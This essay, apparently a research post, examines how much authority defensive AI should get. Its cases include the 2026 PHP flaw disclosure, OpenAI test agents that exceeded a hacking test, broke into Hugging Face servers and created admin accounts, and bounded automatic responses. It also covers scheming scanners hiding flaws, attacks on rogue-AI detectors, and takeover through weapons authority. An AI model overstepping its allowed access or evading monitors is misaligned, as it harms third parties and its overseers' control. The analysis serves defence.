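PHP runs about 70 percent of websites, and in October 2026 all of them needed urgent repair. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* traces the problem to 2024, when a developer noticed signs of trouble in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody had shown how to attack it, every proposed repair had drawbacks, and the work stalled.

On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a way to take over servers through this fault. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says the researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, and another company, Wiz, reported a different method of attack on 24 August. The maintainers made the repair their top priority and planned to release it on 22 October, about ten weeks after the first report.

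A delay like that gives attackers time to find the flaw themselves. If they had a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, they would have about a 22 percent chance over ten weeks. In this case, the PHP Foundation's director told Reuters that she knew of no attack before the announcement (*PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*, The Straits Times).

The secrecy broke down in the last two days. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers spread online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. The maintainers brought the release forward by a day. Then Chainguard, a company given the repair early in confidence, published repaired software more than six hours before the agreed time. Attackers can compare repaired software with the old version to see what changed. PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) likewise warns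 that posting a repair publicly reveals the flaw. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026) reports a claim by the security researcher Himanshu Anand that AI can turn a repair into a working attack in 30 minutes.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempted attacks in the hours before the announcement. It saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to a post by its chief executive quoted in ITPro's *‘I've not seen anything like this in a long, long time’*. Many site owners could not react that quickly. Nearly 73 percent of PHP installations ran versions that PHP's developers no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. Dozens of UK government services went offline as a precaution.

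The damage was nonetheless small. Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the attack was much harder to carry out on a live site than in a demonstration. Cloudflare had also started filtering out attacks about eleven hours before the official release, going by the time given in Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026), and it didn't need permission to change the sites to do so. More break-ins may still come to light, but so far the case suggests that a slow repair need not be disastrous when defenders have other protection.

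### Who may use a model and what it may do

To confirm a flaw, a defender has to build much the same attack as a criminal would, so developers have restricted access to the models that are best at it. In June, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), so the restrictions give defenders only a head start.

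OpenAI has offered its models at several levels of access. *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* (Morris) describes two that it introduced in August for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue gives them GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for security work, and Daybreak Red gives them specialised models that refuse fewer requests. Many defenders had been running into refusals from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). When OpenAI began releasing the more powerful GPT-6 Astra in September, it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

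These rules govern who may use a model and for what, and are separate from limits on what the model may do once it is running. A bank on Anthropic's list might run Mythos Preview, which very few people can use, on a copy of its code on a computer with no network connection. The model would have little opportunity there. A public model would have much more if someone gave it the administrator password to a web server.

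Vetting users protects against criminals misusing a model, but it does little against a misaligned model. Refusals have the same limitation, because a scheming model could turn down a criminal's request and still attack a network for its own purposes. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that Astra had gone beyond the scope of its task in a simulation, and a list of approved users would not prevent that. To reduce that danger, developers have to limit the tools and access the model has, as Anthropic did when it suspended some cyber evaluations.

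Vetting can even put a misaligned model closer to important systems. Anthropic chose organisations whose software matters most, and estimated that for most of the new ones, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. If those organisations connect the model to their live networks, it will have far more opportunity to cause harm than it would with ordinary customers. OpenAI says it monitors its more permissive models and controls their use more tightly, which addresses part of this risk.

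### Whether defenders can stay ahead

Attackers will eventually have models as good as the defenders', and they need only one unrepaired flaw. Suppose defenders have repaired 95 percent of a program's flaws, and an attacker finds ten of the original flaws at random. The chance that at least one is unrepaired is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If defenders repair 99 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

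The real odds may be better for defenders, because similar models tend to find the same flaws. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the problems in PHP within two weeks. Repairing every flaw one model can find therefore removes many of those an attacker with a similar model would find. Developers can also scan their code before release, when outsiders usually can't see it. Anthropic hopes this will eventually give defenders a permanent advantage.

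If the scanning model is scheming, the same similarity helps it, because a copy of it elsewhere could find and use any flaws it left unreported. Scanning the code again with models from other developers would make this harder. Repairs also don't stop an attacker who has stolen a valid password or talked an employee into helping, so they could be only one of the measures that contain a rogue system.

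### Installing repairs

The case for giving an AI access to live systems depends mainly on speed. If attackers have a working attack 30 minutes after a repair comes out, an organisation that installs updates once a week will be exposed for about three and a half days on average. Nobody can approve updates one by one for several million websites in half an hour, so the owners have to authorise them in advance.

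An ordinary update program can hold the access needed to install repairs, and it installs only releases that carry the maintainers' digital signature. Such a program has no goals and needs no intelligence. The AI that found the flaw and wrote the repair can stay offline. Most software repair therefore doesn't require high-opportunity deployment of AI.

Automatic updates are also risky because a faulty or malicious repair spreads as quickly as a good one. A company could install each update on 1 percent of its machines and watch them for an hour before continuing, but the other 99 percent would remain exposed for half an hour after attackers were ready. Filtering like Cloudflare's can partly protect them in the meantime. If maintainers approve repairs they don't understand, the AI that wrote them has considerable influence over everyone who installs them, even if it has no access to live machines.

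An update program also can't do much for a website that runs a ten-year-old version of PHP, because the site's own code may stop working on a newer one. An AI could rewrite and test that code on a copy of the site, using invented customer data, until everything works. The owner or the hosting company would then replace the old site with the new one. This takes longer than an automatic update, but the owner can do it before the next emergency.

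Many small sites have nobody who could make even that change, and an AI with administrator rights would help them most. An owner could keep a backup and give the AI access to one server for one evening. But giving the same model standing access to a hosting company's million servers would be a high-opportunity deployment, even if its permissions on each server were modest.

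## Stopping a rogue AI or a hostile actor during an attack

Repairing flaws in advance closes many routes into a network, but an attacker may still find a flaw that nobody has repaired. The defender then has to detect the intrusion and stop it while it is still spreading. The case for giving a defensive AI wide authority is strongest here, because the defender is working on a network that is in use and the attacker determines how fast it must respond.

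One argument for high-opportunity deployment is that human approval is too slow to stop an AI attacker. The attacker acts within seconds at any hour, while a person who must approve each countermeasure takes minutes, or hours if the alarm comes at night. By then the attacker has moved to another machine. On this argument, defenders must therefore let an AI act without asking, and because nobody can predict which countermeasure will work, they must also let it choose from almost any. Figures from an intrusion in July 2026 can be used to test the claims about time, but the step from acting quickly to acting without limits needs separate support.

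### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into some of the computers behind Hugging Face's live service. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a hacking test and went looking for the answers. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. OpenAI later established that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

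According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort through its security records, such as logins and network connections, and separate serious signals from harmless ones. Several of these signals together revealed an intrusion. The company then fixed the security flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen passwords and keys, and tightened the rules on what could run on its systems. The disclosure credits AI with detecting and analysing the attack, but doesn't mention using AI in the steps that ended it.

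The agents had left more than 17,000 recorded events, which would take a person about 140 hours to read at 30 seconds each. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, notes that the records were full of the agents' monologues and test code that looked like malicious software. Hugging Face used AI agents to read everything, reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. These agents finished the analysis, which usually takes days, in hours.

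Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models for this, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, so the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. GLM-5.2 had to read extremely sensitive material, but it didn't have to change anything. The safeguards delayed the defenders, and they would have blocked the requests even if the commercial models had had more authority over the live network.

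### Time to spread and time to approve

Defenders stop an attack in time if

d + a + e < s

where d is the time they take to detect it, a the time a person takes to approve a response, e the time needed to carry it out, and s the time the attacker needs to do serious harm. Letting an AI act on its own removes a.

At Hugging Face, the agents took 4 hours and 53 minutes to get from their first foothold to full control of machines in a cluster, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which relays the company's own timeline. They spread across its infrastructure in under 13 hours, according to SmarterX. The agents took 7,677 actions on the busiest day, or about one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Suppose an alarm had reached an engineer five minutes after the first foothold, and she had spent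 another 25 minutes reading the evidence and approving a response. At the busiest day's rate, the agents would have taken about 160 actions in that half hour, but she would still have approved the response more than four hours before they gained full control.

Detection was the slower part. The agents spent about two and a half days inside, much of it over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's later reconstruction, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The SANS Institute says their early probes each looked too minor to report. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time of the first serious alarm, but the company has since arranged for such alarms to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that nobody read this one right away. An engineer on call would have shortened that delay nearly as much as an AI with authority to act.

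Other attacks leave less time. In May 2026, the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion in which an AI agent went from breaking in to stealing a database in under an hour, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*. The engineer's half hour would use up more than half of that time. An attacker ten times as fast as the one at Hugging Face would have full control in 29 minutes, just before she approved anything. In 2003 the Slammer worm, a program of a few hundred bytes with no intelligence, infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes. Human approval was quick enough for the Hugging Face intrusion, but defenders would be unwise to count on that for the next few years.

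Human approval can also fail when there is plenty of time. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that the test didn't need to stop. Another alarm on 19 July led them, the next day, to connect their agents with the attack on Hugging Face. They removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began shutting down the models involved. By 23 July they had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they shut down one more version they had found still running.

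This attack was therefore easiest to stop inside OpenAI, on or soon after 27 June. Ending a test wastes some computing time, and a fixed rule could have ended this one before anyone investigated. OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as its agents. It ran the review system from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. This result is encouraging, but a test on records of a known attack doesn't measure how often the system would stop harmless work.

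### Authority granted in advance

A rule that stops a test automatically is a middle course between approving every action and letting an AI do anything. Network owners decide beforehand which actions a defensive system may take without approval, and they choose ones that are easy to undo. The standard example is disconnecting one machine for an hour, since someone can reconnect it if the alarm was false.

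A little arithmetic shows why it matters that people can undo the act. Let p be the probability that an attacker controls a machine, L the loss that isolating it would then prevent, and c the cost of isolating it by mistake. Isolating is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means

p > c / (c + L)

If wrongly disconnecting a machine costs $500 and an unchecked intruder costs $100,000, the system should disconnect the machine even when the chance of an intrusion is only half a percent. If shutting down the whole company for a day would cost $50 million and prevent a $100 million loss, the chance of an intrusion should be at least one in three. The system can therefore take cheap actions quickly, on weak evidence, but expensive actions require stronger evidence, which usually takes time to collect anyway.

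The AI doesn't have to hold even this narrow authority itself. It can read the security records and name a machine, while an ordinary program checks the request against fixed limits and disconnects the machine. For a company with 2,000 machines, the limits might be:

- no more than 20 machines disconnected at once
- reconnection after an hour unless a person extends it
- no power to delete data, change passwords or alter the limits
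- no authority over the machines that keep the security records

An attacker who learns of the arrangement may set off false alarms to disrupt the company, but can disconnect only 1 percent of its machines that way. The same limit applies to a misaligned defender, and the last item prevents it from using its 20 disconnections to stop people from monitoring it.

These limits also help a fast attacker, since the twenty-first machine has to wait for a person. The company can raise the limit, but a program allowed to disconnect all 2,000 machines could cause a complete shutdown through a series of individually harmless acts. Some acts are also harder to undo than they look. A hospital can reconnect a bedside monitor after an hour, but the patient may have needed it during that hour. Owners therefore have to sort their machines in advance by how safely they can be disconnected, and many organisations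 don't have an accurate list of what they own.

At Hugging Face, the agents had stolen credentials that worked from other machines, so a defensive system would have needed the right to suspend those credentials as well as disconnect machines. A suspension is usually easy to reverse, but it may interrupt every program that depends on the credential.

None of this deals with attacks that a defensive AI misses, or ignores because a copy of itself is behind them, but decoys can help. The SANS Institute recommends planting fake accounts, credentials and machines throughout a network, because AI agents can't easily tell them from real ones. An honest employee has no reason to use a fake password, so anyone who does is almost certainly an intruder. That puts p close to 1, and a simple program can respond at once without any AI.

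### A detector for the whole world

Critch's "AI immune system", the network of pulse emitters from *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, would extend automatic response from one company to every computer on earth. Some readers asked whether anyone could build the detector needed to trigger the emitters.

One commenter argued that there would be far too much for people to monitor, so computers would have to do it. Recognising a rogue AI is difficult, so the monitoring software would be large and complex, and a rogue AI could probably find a way to attack it. The AI might silence the alarm, take over the decision to fire, or fake the signal that an emitter had worked.

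A second commenter, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, replied that complexity matters less than what the attacker can control. The detector has to read messages that the attacker wrote, so some of its computers will always be exposed. Designers can stop the damage from spreading:

1. Many separate computers read the internet traffic.
2. Each can raise an alarm only through a simple device that fills in a fixed form.
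3. A central computer with no connection to the internet collects the forms.
4. Each reading computer also sends a steady signal, so a crash doesn't go unnoticed.
5. A person examines the alarm and the traffic behind it before anyone acts.

An attacker who captures a reading computer can then send a false alarm or hold back a true one, but can't easily reach the centre. The commenter added that the detector might fail even without an attack, because it didn't recognise the rogue AI. Neither commenter was convinced that "evidence of a rogue AI" describes any definite behaviour.

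The first commenter accepted much of this but then objected that the detector's updates would be vulnerable. An imprecise detector will either shut down innocent computers all the time or let a rogue AI through. A precise one has to stay precise as AI changes, so its makers must either solve a very hard problem once and for all or keep updating it. If they update it, a rogue AI can attack the people and computers that produce the updates.

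Even a very good detector would raise mostly false alarms, because so few computers would be running a rogue AI. Suppose it checks a billion computers a day and wrongly flags one in a million, which is 1,000 false alarms a day. If ten computers are running a rogue AI and it finds all ten, about 99 percent of its alarms are still false. Pausing 1,010 computers for an hour to catch those ten would be tolerable, but destroying that many every day with electromagnetic pulses would not, especially if some were in hospitals or in countries that had never agreed to the system. The immune system is much easier to justify if owners install it on their own machines and it can only pause them.

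### Three last resorts

Pausing individual machines might not be enough if a rogue AI had already copied itself around the world. Vermeer (2025) considers three extreme measures for that case in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research institute RAND. In principle, a state could carry out each one quickly and alone.

| Option | Likely side effects | Does it need AI? |
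|---|---|---|
| A nuclear explosion at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below | Power failures over a huge area, affecting water supplies and hospitals; other states may mistake it for the start of a war | No |
| Shutting down the internet worldwide | Loss of payments, communications and supply systems; defenders also lose contact with one another | No |
| Releasing a specialised AI to fight the rogue one | Damage to innocent systems; the defending AI may itself get out of control | Yes, with access to other people's computers |

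None of the three measures is reliable, and all would cause severe collateral damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), a press summary of the study. People can use the first two to stop computers without giving any AI authority over them, but only by harming nearly everyone who depends on those computers. A rogue AI might also survive on shielded hardware or on machines that keep working without a network.

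The defending AI would need the same affordances that make the rogue AI dangerous, even though it sounds gentler. It would have to enter millions of computers, recognise an opponent that was trying to hide, and remove it before the opponent moved. A narrower version would resemble antivirus software. Owners would install it beforehand, and it would delete only files that matched a description people had approved. This version would require much less trust, but it would miss a rogue AI that had changed its files and would not reach computers whose owners had not installed it.

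Governments might also take longer to identify the attacker than to choose a weapon. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second round, set about a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. One of the main lessons was the need to establish who was behind the attack, because that shapes how other countries respond. An AI that could fire a weapon within a second would be of little use, and very dangerous, while nobody knew where to aim it.

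### Defenders who hold their AI back

Besides responding too slowly in a single attack, defenders who restrict their AI might gradually lose ground to rivals who don't. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, states the condition for avoiding this. For any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people of similar size must have a comparable strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. If the assumption holds and aligned systems start with most of the world's resources, they can copy whatever works and keep their share.

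Restrictions may make the assumption false. Suppose that unrestricted systems start with 1 percent of all resources and restricted ones with 99 percent. If both grow at the same rate, their shares stay the same. If the unrestricted systems grow by 10 percent a month and the restricted ones by only 5 percent, because people have to approve their actions, the two sides have equal resources after about eight years.

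In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai argues that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that pursues the user's real interests with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned systems can exploit those mistakes. People may also be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand. Christiano answers that he imagines the user asking the AI to make money and to make sure that the user stays in control of it, rather than giving orders as specific as "start a car company". Wei Dai objects that Christiano seems to assume narrow instructions when arguing that such an AI is safe, and broad ones when arguing that it can compete.

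Christiano denies switching between the two. He says that the narrow methods are for training, and that the finished system would serve what its user would want on reflection. This may answer the charge of inconsistency, but the finished system then has a budget, long-term plans and much freedom in choosing its methods. It competes by having high opportunity, so its users have to rely on its motives.

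The law also restricts defenders. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI answers to people and companies who must obey the law, so they may not be able to let it stop an AI that ignores the law. Hugging Face could clean up its own servers but had no right to break into OpenAI's and stop the agents there. The two companies worked out what had happened by comparing the stolen credentials each had found.

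But the assumption concerns a long competition for influence, in which falling behind means losing. A network's defender doesn't have to match everything an attacker can do. Hugging Face owned its machines and could rebuild them, cancel their keys or unplug them, and the agents had no equivalent move. Owners lose this advantage if the attacker's aim is destruction. Nobody can undo the release of a virus by copying the strategy of whoever released it, so defences against that sort of attack need to be in place beforehand.

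### Defences prepared beforehand

Several defences work without giving any AI authority during an attack. For example, companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. A narrow model that sees only the sequence can help with the comparison, and an expert can take a week to review a doubtful order. This screening fails if a buyer finds a supplier that doesn't do it. If nine out of ten suppliers screen their orders, a buyer who approaches ten at random has about a 65 percent chance of finding one that doesn't (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a determined buyer will look for those suppliers first.

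Protective equipment depends less on catching the attacker. A well-fitted mask can filter out 95 percent of airborne particles whether a person or an AI designed the virus. But masks have to be stockpiled before the outbreak, because factories can't make hundreds of millions in a few days. AI could help design better masks or plan the stockpiles, and people could take their time testing the results.

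Monitoring AI chips, which MIRI's draft treaty would require everywhere, would also limit where a rogue AI could run. Inspectors can do most of the monitoring with sales records and visits to data centres. Monitoring would work best against systems that need thousands of advanced chips, and poorly against any that can run on an ordinary computer.

States can also deter one another. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state making a bid for dominance through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps escalating to strikes on data centres. The threat alone could discourage such a bid. Large AI projects take months, so leaders would usually have time to decide for themselves. Deterrence depends on rivals noticing the project and reading one another's intentions correctly. It also does little against a rogue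 AI, which has no cities to protect and may not care what happens to the country it came from.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States concentrate on resilience and on ways to counter hostile military AI. They treat this as separate from both winning the race to advanced AI and slowing it down. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* explains that if defenders could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm, they would be protected against misaligned systems as well as criminals, hostile states and companies that controlled AI. The essay discusses a RAND paper that describes such safeguards as practical for American infrastructure. However, the essay's title calls hardening difficult, and nobody has tested any of these defences against a superintelligence.

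Prepared defences also lose effectiveness over time. Attackers find ways around a screening list, and masks deteriorate in storage. Keeping these defences up to date is slower work than fighting off an attack, and people can check it. A society that has done it well also has more time to respond when an attack comes, because s in the earlier formula is longer.

### Authority to use force

If preparation fails, a state may conclude that it has to destroy a data centre in another country. MIRI's draft treaty allows for this in an emergency and leaves the decision to governments. AI could help without controlling weapons, for example by searching satellite images for buildings that use a suspicious amount of power, which inspectors or analysts could then check.

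Letting an AI order the strike is harder to justify, because a mistaken strike kills people and may start a war. This makes c enormous in the formula for isolating a machine. If a mistaken strike would be a hundred times as bad as letting the project continue, striking makes sense only when the evidence makes it 99 percent certain that the strike is not a mistake. Evidence that strong about a hidden project in a hostile country will rarely arrive in seconds, so its owners gain very little from an AI that can decide in seconds.

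Militaries already grant their systems some authority in advance. Warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too late. Sailors switch these guns on when they expect an attack, and the guns can hit only targets within a few kilometres. An AI that selects targets abroad would have far more authority, but rivalry could lead militaries to that point gradually, as each side gives its systems more range and less supervision to keep up with the other.

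Weapons also differ from the other affordances in this section because they are useful for nearly any goal. Commanding drones and missiles would help an AI take over a country far more than being able to disconnect 20 machines would, and the AI would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers, who might refuse an unlawful order. If such an AI were misaligned, it would not have to escape containment first, because its government would already have armed it and authorised it to fire without asking.
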